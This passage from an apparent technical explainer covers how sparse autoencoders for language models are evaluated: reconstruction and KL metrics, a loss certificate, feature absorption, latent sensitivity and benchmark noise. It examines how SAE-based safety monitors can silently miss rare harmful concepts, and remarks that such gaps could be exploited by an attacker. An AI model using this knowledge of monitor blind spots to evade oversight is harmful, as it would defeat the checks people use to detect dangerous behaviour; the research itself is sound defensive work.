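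*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed expressing the lost performance as lost training compute. A language model's loss falls predictably as its developer uses more compute to train it, so a patched model's loss matches that of some model trained with less compute. The paper's SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss against the zero baseline, but the patched model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A small drop in performance can correspond to a large drop in compute because, late in training, reducing the loss even slightly takes a great deal of compute.

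Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole list of probabilities. If the original model gives each possible token a probability p and the patched model gives it q, then:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities for the next word and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gives "yes" 50%, "no" 40% and "maybe" 10%, and the patched model swaps the last two probabilities. If the next word is "yes", the loss is 0.69 nats for both models, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. The average loss can also stay the same when the patched model predicts some tokens better and others worse. KL divergence can't cancel out this way because it is never negative. It is therefore the better measure of whether the patched model still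 behaves like the original, though it too is normally averaged over tokens.

Auditors sometimes apply the same idea to one latent at a time. They set it to zero, record how much the loss rises, and start with the latents that raise it most. Massive activations also interfere with this ranking. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Many of the top-ranked latents helped rebuild the dominant direction, which each SAE had divided up differently. Leaving such latents out of the ranking raised the share of top latents with a match to between 77.5% and 96% across the models they tested, with no retraining.

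### Reading a sparsity–fidelity curve

Using more latents on each token almost always improves the reconstruction, so explained variance or added loss means little without L0, the average number of latents active per token. Researchers train several SAEs of each design at different sparsity levels and plot reconstruction quality against L0 to get a sparsity–fidelity curve.

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) compared TopK with their own design, AEN-SAE, on Pythia-70M. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents. A latent counted as dead if it never became active in the test.

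| Approximate L0 | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.0% | 63.2% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| 32 | 76.0% | 71.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 90.4% | 85.4% | 12.0% | 3.1% |

At each level of sparsity, TopK explains four or five percentage points more of the variance than AEN-SAE. AEN-SAE therefore needs more latents to reach the same quality, which gives an auditor more to read on every token. Both curves flatten as they rise. TopK gains eight points going from 16 to 32 latents, but only another 14 from the next 96. If one design's curve is always above the other's, it reconstructs better at any sparsity. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many latents per token the team can handle.

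Comparing single points from different parts of the two curves can reverse the result. AEN-SAE with 128 latents explains more than TopK with 32, even though TopK explains more at every matched level. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing them with baselines trained in the same way. Dictionary size also needs to match, because Gao and colleagues point out that low error is easier to reach with a larger dictionary.

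A worse dictionary can have a higher reconstruction-sparsity curve. On Llama 3.1 8B, with about 64 active latents, Chaudhry and colleagues found that TopK explained 58% of the variance and AEN-SAE 40%, but 80% of the TopK latents were dead, against 45% for AEN-SAE. Someone choosing by the curve would have picked a dictionary of 131,072 latents with only about 26,000 live latents. Part of the problem was that they trained the SAEs without the usual remedies for dead latents. Gao and colleagues used those remedies, and only 7% of the latents in their much larger dictionary were dead. A team should ask for the share of dead latents alongside the curve, since it is easy to measure.

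Whether a plot's vertical axis shows reconstruction error or added loss can also change which SAE looks better. On Pythia-160M, Yin and colleagues measured a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 155 and a TopK SAE with an L0 of 160. The TopK SAE had the lower reconstruction error (0.0130 against 0.0134) but added more loss (0.125 nats against 0.116). The differences are small, but they fit a result from Gao and colleagues, who found that the relationship between reconstruction error and added loss differed between SAE designs. When they varied only the dictionary size, error predicted added loss very well. Reconstruction error is therefore a reasonable way to compare TopK SAEs of different sizes, but a weaker way to compare a TopK SAE with an SAE of another design.

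Karvonen and colleagues regard a good sparsity–fidelity curve as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, particularly because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that some SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in artificial data but recovered almost none of its true features.

### How a good average can conceal a safety failure

Suppose a cheaper SAE reconstructs activations perfectly except along one direction, v, where it always outputs the average value. Its squared error on each token is the squared deviation from that average, so its mean squared error is the variance along v. If v holds 0.1% of the total variance, the FVU is 0.1% and the explained variance is 99.9%. But a probe that reads only along v would give every token the same score when run on the reconstructions.

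A direction can account for that little variance simply because its concept is rare. A feature that adds a strength a on a fraction p of tokens, and nothing on the others, has a variance of p(1 − p)a². If its strength is 10 on one token in 10,000, its variance is about 0.01, which is 0.1% of a total variance of 10. But on the tokens where it appears, its squared strength is 100, ten times the average squared distance of an activation from the mean. An SAE can therefore lose a feature that dominates every activation in which it occurs and still explain 99.9% of the variance.

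Average loss has the same weakness. If patching adds five nats of loss on one token in 10,000 and changes nothing elsewhere, the mean rises by only 0.0005 nats. Yet five nats is enough to cut the probability of the right word from 90% to 0.6%. In the earlier example, this error would raise the patched loss from 2.6000 to 2.6005 and lower loss recovered by about 0.005 percentage points. Harmful exchanges are also one in 10,000 in the invented service with a million exchanges a day, so a tool could fail on every one of them without visibly changing either score.

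Errors can matter even when they are small on every token. A linear probe with weights w and offset b gives an activation the score w·x + b. If it reads the reconstruction instead, the score is w·x̂ + b. Writing the reconstruction error as e = x − x̂, the score falls by:

(w·x + b) − (w·x̂ + b) = w·e

The effect depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. In the four-number activation used earlier to show how an SAE works, the error was (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0, −1, 0) and no offset scores the original activation at 1.0 and the reconstruction at 0.8, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would flag the original but not the reconstruction. A probe with weights (1, 0, 1, 0), which have the same length, scores both at 2.4.

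For fixed lengths of w and e, the change is largest when they point along the same line, where it equals the product of their lengths, and zero when they are at right angles. MSE depends only on the length of e, so it can't distinguish these cases. A team that already has a probe can measure w·e directly, without new labels, by running the probe on both the activations and their reconstructions.

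All these averages also depend on the text used to measure them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike an SAE's training text often have larger reconstruction errors and take more latents to describe. An average measured on web pages may not hold for jailbreaks or long agent transcripts.

A monitor that runs an SAE has both x and x̂ for every token, so it can raise an alert when the reconstruction error is unusually large. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) proposed a similar alarm based on the number of active latents, which jumped on inputs such as random noise. An attacker's prompt is usually much closer to ordinary text than noise is, so this result is weak evidence that the alarm would catch one. Even when the error is small, the missing part might lie along a direction that a probe needs.

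### Structure in the reconstruction error

If reconstruction errors pointed in random directions, they would rarely affect a probe's output much. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the part of a random error that falls along any one direction is typically about 1/64 of the error's length, because 64 is the square root of 4,096.

Real errors are far from random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied what public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B failed to reconstruct, using about 247,000 activations. A linear model that predicted each error from the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with linear models usually explaining 70–95% of its variance.

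A linear map could predict the errors this well only if the SAEs were consistently failing on certain parts of the activation space. If a concept that matters for safety lies in one of those parts, the SAE will tend to lose it every time, and averaging over more tokens won't help.

Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. They could predict much of how a large SAE's error varied from token to token by multiplying a small SAE's error by a constant. If a team wants to replace a large SAE with a small one, close agreement between the two may only mean that they fail on the same tokens, so the team needs a test that doesn't rely on the larger SAE being right.

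Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error levelled off above zero as they added latents to an SAE's dictionary. To see why, Engels and colleagues split each error into the part that their linear model could predict and the part that it couldn't. In the middle layers they studied, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features the smaller SAEs had not learned. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at a given L0 (the average number of active latents), which limits how much a bigger dictionary can reduce the error.

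They then trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and predictions about its latents based on their descriptions were wrong about five percentage points more often. These differences are modest, but they support the view that the unpredictable part contains fewer ordinary features for an SAE to find. Both parts added to the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise.

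When Engels and colleagues kept the SAE dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with a search for better latent strengths on each token, the total FVU fell by only 3–5%, and the unpredictable part hardly changed. A slower encoder would therefore recover little of what these SAEs miss.

SAE errors probably disrupt a model about as much as other realistic changes of the same size to its activations. Gurnee reported in 2024 that these errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same length, but Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee later found that the effect disappeared when the comparison used the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction. The most likely explanation is that models are insensitive to most random directions. A team that tests its monitor by adding random noise to activations will therefore probably underestimate the effect of switching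 to reconstructions.

### A certificate for SAE reconstructions

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, tried to turn measurements of lost performance into a formal guarantee. They asked whether an SAE's reconstructions preserve a model's predictions well enough to set an upper bound on the original model's average loss. Their certificate is such a bound, and it holds with 95% confidence for new text of the same kind. They measure loss in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

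They first run 2.24 million tokens of web text through the model and the SAE, keep the 64 strongest latents on each token, and list every latent that appears. This list is the feature pool. On separate text, they then patch the model with reconstructions and calculate:

original model's loss ≤ proxy risk + reconstruction-loss gap + (Δ × support mismatch)

The proxy risk is the average loss of the patched model when it can use only latents in the pool. For Llama-3-8B, patched at layer 30 of 32, the proxy risk was 6.206 bits, compared with 5.289 bits for the original model.

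The reconstruction-loss gap is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the patched model, with one difference per 32-token sequence. Gains on one sequence therefore can't offset losses on another, but gains and losses within a sequence can cancel. At layer 30 the gap was 0.915 bits.

Support mismatch is the share of new inputs that require a latent outside the pool. For each of these inputs, the certificate uses the worst case, Δ, which is the largest possible difference in loss and is about 17 bits for Llama. At layer 30 the mismatch was 0.29%, which adds 0.049 bits. When the pool was built from only 0.28 million tokens of text, the mismatch was 25%, so this term depends heavily on how much text the team uses.

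The three terms add up to 7.17 bits. An allowance for testing only a sample of 10,000 sequences raises the ceiling to 7.92 bits. The researchers point out that testing the model directly on the same number of sequences gives a much lower ceiling on its loss, 5.50 bits. Going through the SAE is therefore worthwhile only for learning about the reconstructions.

Here are the results for the main SAE they tested on each model, in bits, with 10,000 sequences:

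| Model and layer | Original loss | Proxy risk | Ceiling | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 8.28 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 7.72 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 7.92 | 16.97 |

The losses look high partly because the method mixes every prediction equally with a uniform guess, which keeps the loss from becoming infinite. All three SAEs pass easily. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal decide whether an SAE has passed using a stricter version of the certificate, which allows for every possible pool of the same size, and all three pass that too. The table doesn't show that one model is easier to certify than another, because the SAEs came from different developers and the layers are at different depths.

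The results for Llama-3-8B depended strongly on the layer. In the next table, the lowest possible ceiling is the sum of the three terms, with no allowance for sampling. Agreement is how often the original and patched models had the same most likely next token.

| Layer | Proxy risk | Reconstruction-loss gap | Support mismatch | Lowest possible ceiling | Sequences needed to pass | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
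| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | Never passes | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | Never passes | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | Never passes | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | Never passes | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 450,000 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 150,000 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 90,000 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 10,000 | 67.0% |

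Layers 4 to 16 can't pass with any amount of test text, because their ceilings start above the pass mark of 16.97 bits. Proxy risk and the reconstruction-loss gap account for nearly all of those starting values. Errors at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two further layers, while errors at layers 24 to 30 hardly grew at all. The later SAEs also reconstructed their own layer more faithfully.

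Some of the Llama SAEs' failure at early layers could come from the test's limit of 64 latents per token, since their developers trained them to use 192. GPT-2 Small had nearly the same ceiling at all six layers tested, from layer 0 to layer 10, so the pattern across Llama's layers doesn't hold for every model. A team that reads activations from a middle layer needs figures for that layer and for the SAE it uses.

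The pass mark is the loss of a uniform guesser, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For Llama's 128,256 tokens, that loss is log₂(128,256) = 16.97 bits. This is an extremely low standard for a language model, because a predictor that used only each token's overall frequency would easily beat it.

Layer 20 meets the standard even though the patched model predicts the same next token as the original only 36% of the time. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning with two options per question, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 56.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it fell from 63.4% to 44.1%.

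Even at layer 30, the best case, the SAE could fail badly on many inputs and still pass. Its lowest possible ceiling is 9.8 bits below the pass mark. Any extra loss in the patched model counts twice, once in the proxy risk and once in the gap, so the worst possible failure on a given input adds at most 34 bits. If a quarter of all inputs failed that badly, the ceiling would rise by at most 8.5 bits, and the SAE would still pass given enough test text. A pass therefore can't rule out a failure on one input in 10,000, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

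One of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's experiments shows how insensitive average loss is to rare latents. They removed every latent that had appeared on fewer than 50 of the 2.24 million tokens from the layer-30 pool, which was about 13% of the dictionary. Although 89% of test inputs needed at least one of the missing latents, the proxy risk rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. If one of those latents had represented nerve agents, the loss would not have revealed its removal.

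The support-mismatch term did respond, and the thinned pool failed the certificate. But that term gives a missing latent for an obscure punctuation mark the same weight as a missing latent for nerve agents. It also counts only latents that the SAE has learned, so a concept without a latent can't cause a mismatch. If that concept is rare enough, it will barely affect the other two terms either.

The certificate's individual measurements are more useful than its overall verdict. A large reconstruction-loss gap means that the SAE is losing information the model uses, whereas a large mismatch may only mean that the team built its pool from too little text. For a safety decision, the team would have to measure the gap on text that contains the harms it is looking for. The overall verdict is too coarse to detect even fairly crude damage to the input. All three SAEs still passed when random tokens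 replaced 15% of the text, and they failed only when the whole text was random.

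## Testing whether latents match concepts and can be explained

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its latents match nothing a person would recognise, so researchers also test latents individually. They check whether a latent picks out a named concept, whether a short description predicts when it fires (has a strength above zero), and whether changing it has the expected effect.

### Sparse probing

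Sparse probing measures how well a few latents detect a concept that the tester has named and labelled. Karvonen and colleagues run it in five steps:

1. Pass labelled texts through the model and the SAE, for example biographies of nurses and of people in other professions.
2. Average each latent's strength over the tokens of each text.
3. Compare each latent's mean strength on texts with and without the concept, and keep the k latents with the largest differences.
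4. Train a linear probe on those k strengths, using 4,000 texts.
5. Measure the probe's accuracy on 1,000 texts that it has not seen.

With k = 1, a high score means a single latent can stand in for the concept, as an auditor assumes when reading a latent's name. With a larger k, the probe can combine latents that each cover part of the concept. If k is very large, the test is close to training an ordinary probe, and a high score shows only that the information is somewhere in the SAE.

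Comparing scores at different values of k can show how an SAE has divided a concept among its latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found an SAE with two latents for words beginning with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. The probe did much better with both latents than with either alone. This division is called feature splitting, and it does little harm if the tester finds all the latents for the concept.

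A high score can also come from testing on texts where the concept is unrealistically common. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, at least 20% of the texts contain the concept. At 20%, a latent that fires on 90% of those texts and 1% of the others would be about 97% accurate. The monitor in the earlier example of a million exchanges a day had the same two rates, but almost all its alarms were false. The tests also cover only concepts with ready-made labels, such as professions, languages and news topics.

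### Automated interpretability scores

An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it fires. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, a model reads passages that activate the latent, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description. A judge model then gets the description and 14 unmarked passages in random order, four that activate the latent and ten of random text. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

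A score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that always predicted "doesn't fire" would score 10 out of 14, or 71%. A judge that rejected all the random passages but recognised only two of the other four would score 86%.

Random passages are also easy to reject. Suppose a latent fires only on nerve agents but is described as "chemistry". The judge will probably get a perfect score, because the four nerve-agent passages are about chemistry and the random ones aren't. An auditor who trusted the description would wrongly expect the latent to fire on homework about acids. A tester can catch this mistake by replacing some of the random passages with near misses, such as passages about school chemistry.

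Descriptions that are too broad do seem to be a problem. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new passages that would activate a given latent. In early trials, the passages were less likely to activate it when the prompt included an automated description as well as examples. Some of the descriptions they inspected were too general and imprecise.

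In another version of the test, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) scored latents this way, but on the same passages the model had used to write the descriptions. Its scores therefore measure how well a description summarises those passages, and may overstate how well it predicts firing on new text. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) avoided this problem by using 15 passages to write each description and 15 unseen ones to test it.

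### Human ratings

Before relying on automated scores, researchers can ask people whether latents make sense. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to compare standard SAEs with gated SAEs, which separately determine which latents are active and how strongly. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which type of SAE each came from. For each latent, they looked for an explanation of when it fired, particularly on the passages that activated it most strongly, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable.

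The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0, and compared gated and standard latents in pairs matched by model, layer and rater. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The p-value was 0.060, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated latents were at least comparable to standard ones but not definitely better. This conclusion is fair because the interval makes a large disadvantage unlikely.

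The later paper *Jumping Ahead* compared gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Five raters judged 405 latents and found the three designs about equally interpretable. Automated scores for many more latents differed little on average between designs, but much more between latents of the same design. A team choosing a latent to monitor therefore needs that latent's own score, because the average for its SAE is a poor predictor of it.

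Automated scores agree fairly well with human judgements. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini matched people's judgements 97.3% of the time, though the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. The correlation is probably more informative, because match rates can be high just because most answers are obvious. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated interpretations of 40 latents without seeing the automated scores. An automated system agreed with each of them on more than 92% of pass-or-fail decisions, about as often as they agreed with each other.

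*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) removed the written description from the test. The rater sees several passages and tries to find the one on which the latent doesn't fire. Across 56 latents, the correlation between human and model accuracy ranged from 0.64 for a small Llama model to 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a smaller comparison, the correlation between two people was 0.87.

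A capable language model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human rater on these tasks. But both human and model ratings are based mainly on passages where the latent fires, so they would not detect its failure to fire on other passages about the same concept.

### Tests that change the latents

RAVEL, a test that Karvonen and colleagues include in their benchmark, checks whether an SAE gives separate latents to separate facts. A model knows that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. The tester tries to make it place Paris in Japan without changing the language:

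1. Run the SAE on the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo".
2. Use training examples to learn which latents carry the country.
3. Replace those latents' strengths for Paris with their strengths for Tokyo.
4. Turn the edited strengths back into an activation, put it into the model, and let the model complete sentences about Paris.

The cause score measures how often the country changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often other facts, such as the language, stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. A high score means the tester can change one fact without disturbing the others.

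Because the overall score is the average of isolation and cause, a score near 0.5 can mean complete failure. If the edit does nothing, isolation is close to 1 and cause is close to 0. If the edit turns everything about Paris into Tokyo, the two scores are reversed, but the average is the same. A tester should look at each score separately. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the tester has found every latent for the country. Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few important latents can be enough to alter the model's behaviour.

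Their other two tests set latents to zero and measure the effect on linear probes. In targeted probe perturbation, the tester trains a probe for each of several classes, such as dentists and attorneys, and zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in that class's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the other classes. If the dentist probe's accuracy falls by 30 percentage points and the others fall by an average of 2, the score is 28 points.

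Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe learns to use gender as well as profession. The tester removes the latents most relevant to gender and measures accuracy on a balanced set:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − original accuracy)

If removal raises accuracy from 65% to 80%, and an unbiased probe reaches 95%, the score is 0.5. High scores on both tests suggest that a small group of latents holds most of one concept and little of the others. The result depends on the number of latents removed, and Karvonen and colleagues mainly report results for 20. Both tests measure only what a probe can read, so they don't show whether the language model uses those latents.

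### Feature absorption

A latent can appear to represent a general concept but consistently fail to fire on some examples of it. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that fired on most words beginning with S. It didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter from the activation. A latent that responded to variants of "short" fired instead.

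The "short" latent had taken over part of the general latent's function, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" probe as the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount in the probe's direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. When they first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, setting it to zero no longer had much effect.

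Absorption happens because SAE training rewards sparsity. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two directions at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for everything else about the word, each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs both to be active, with a total strength of 2. An SAE with a single latent pointing halfway between the directions can produce the same activation with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The second solution has a smaller sparsity penalty in a ReLU SAE, and it leaves room for another active latent in a TopK SAE. Jin and colleagues proved that both kinds of training favour absorption in a simple two-latent case like this.

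Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data made from four known features. The SAE learned one latent for each feature when the features occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present. Reconstruction error can't reveal this because the SAE reconstructs the data equally well either way.

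To measure absorption in real SAEs, they looked for words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but on which none of the main latents for that letter fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent, pointing partly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

If the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words beginning with S and 50 of them are absorbed, the absorption rate is 5%. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents per token.

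This rate probably understates the problem because it misses cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several other latents share its function. Karvonen and colleagues' version includes these cases by measuring how much of the first-letter signal comes from latents other than the main ones. If the main latent contributes 3 units and the others contribute 1 in total, the score for that word is 0.25. At their default settings, any latent that contributes even slightly in the right direction can count as absorbing, so this version may include some harmless overlap. Both versions test only first letters, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a latent for a dangerous subject has no gaps.

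For a researcher browsing latents, absorption is often only a nuisance. A latent might seem to represent requests for dangerous chemistry but not fire on nerve agents, which have their own latent. The researcher still learns that the model represents dangerous chemistry, and may find the nerve-agent latent later. But a monitor that uses only the general latent would miss every request about nerve agents. Its recall might still be 95% if those requests made up 5% of the harmful ones, but the misses would all be about one subject, which an attacker could exploit.

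A larger dictionary could even create this gap, because it has room for a separate nerve-agent latent, which may absorb part of the general one. The team could monitor both latents if it knew about them. It could also run a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which still contains the general signal.

Some newer SAE designs reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest rates in Jin and colleagues' comparison but reconstructed activations less well. Jin and colleagues' method, C2R, adds a training penalty that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a concept. It reduced absorption less than Matryoshka SAEs did, but without harming reconstruction. Neither eliminated absorption, so a team using either one should still check for gaps in the latents it plans to monitor.

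### Precision and sensitivity

How well a latent works as a detector depends on its precision and its sensitivity. Precision is the share of the passages it fires on that fit its description. Sensitivity is the share of the passages about the concept that it fires on, which is the same as recall when the concept is the harm being monitored. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages contain harmful requests, and a latent fires on 60 passages, 57 of them harmful. Its precision is 95%, but its sensitivity is 57%. Someone who read only those 60 passages would overestimate the latent because they would not see the 43 harmful passages it missed.

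Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without using written descriptions, so that a bad description couldn't make a good latent look unreliable. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity was the share of these new passages that activated it. In a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

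The quality of the new passages doesn't seem to explain why they failed to activate the latents. Human raters compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that had activated it, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's usual examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages may be too high, because the researchers left out latents that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when they shortened the passages. In the largest SAEs, this excluded 79% of the latents, and a latent for an unusual harm could easily be among them.

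In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran TopK SAEs on texts and their paraphrases. They measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent that was active on the original was also active on the paraphrase. In GPT-2, latents active on at least half of the activations had a sensitivity of 0.96 or higher. Latents active on only 0.5–5% of activations, which the researchers call rare, had much lower sensitivity.

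To find the cause, they separately varied the dictionary size and the number of latents allowed on each token. The table gives the average sensitivity of the rare latents.

| What varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents allowed per token (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Allowing more latents made the rare ones less reliable, while dictionary size made little difference. In the largest dictionary, the same increase from 32 to 128 latents reduced reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. Someone choosing between these SAEs by reconstruction error would therefore pick the one whose rare latents were most likely to disappear when the text was paraphrased.

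A latent just above a TopK SAE's cutoff can fall below it after a small change in wording. When the SAE keeps the top 128 latents, many near the cutoff have almost equal scores. In one example, a latent fell from 128th to 155th after a paraphrase. In the group of latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest from it.

Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty. When a latent is active on the original text, the penalty keeps it ranked above its competitors on the paraphrase. In GPT-2, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents on new text from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The gain was smaller in a Qwen model (0.929 to 0.946) and absent in Gemma 2 9B, so a team can't assume that the penalty will help with its own model.

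These figures may not carry over directly to live monitoring. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text and compared that average with the one for its paraphrase, whereas a monitor usually reads one token at a time. Some latents may represent particular words or grammar, and these should stop firing when the wording changes.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with average sensitivity rising slightly as more latents were active. Rarity doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, because they included latents that fired as few as 15 times in 2 million tokens, far less often than Huang and colleagues' "rare" ones. It may come from the averaging, or from testing paraphrases instead of new passages on the same theme. Avoiding TopK isn't a reliable solution, since ReLU SAEs had the lowest sensitivity of the seven designs Tian and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B.

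Neither study measured sensitivity specifically for harmful requests. A team that wants to monitor a latent can paraphrase harmful requests it already has and count how often the latent still fires. The test should include requests the latent missed, because paraphrasing only the ones it caught would hide any gaps left by absorption.

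## Whether benchmark scores predict useful tools

Benchmark scores are usually the first evidence a team can get about a cheaper SAE, because the standard tests don't require examples of harm or a model with a planted flaw. The scores help only if higher-scoring SAEs are also better tools. Researchers have found that benchmarks can reveal a badly broken SAE, but that several popular scores are too noisy or misleading for choosing between two working ones.

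### SAEBench and the Matryoshka result

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for SAEBench, covering seven designs, dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They ran eight tests on these SAEs: loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), spurious correlation removal (SCR) and unlearning. The unlearning test measures whether suppressing certain latents makes a model forget biology without damaging its other knowledge.

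On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so a team choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected them. But they scored best on five of the eight tests (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), mainly at L0 values between 40 and 200. On absorption and SCR, their margin over other designs was 30–40%.

The results also show that a smaller SAE, which needs less compute, can be better than a large one for some purposes. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and interpretability generally improved for every design. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR scores fell for most of the other designs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts among more latents, so removing a fixed number of latents removes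 less of the concept. Removing more latents didn't eliminate the larger dictionaries' disadvantage.

Most scores came close to their final values after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens, but stopping there could still reduce quality. Karvonen and colleagues caution that small gains in a score can reflect large improvements in quality. The scores may also level off early because the tests aren't sensitive enough to detect later improvements.

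Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage at L0 values above 200, where ReLU SAEs did best on sparse probing with one latent. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR, perhaps because the model represents professions and demographic groups less clearly.

### How much a score changes on a repeat run

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of SAEBench's tests. Chanin helped build SAEBench, including its absorption test, which the audit leaves out because that test diagnoses one particular fault.

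The first check was to run each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random choices within the test. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs, each tested once, is:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 sets the confidence level at 95% and allows for having estimated s from only five runs. For a public Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 65,000 latents, the results included:

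| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
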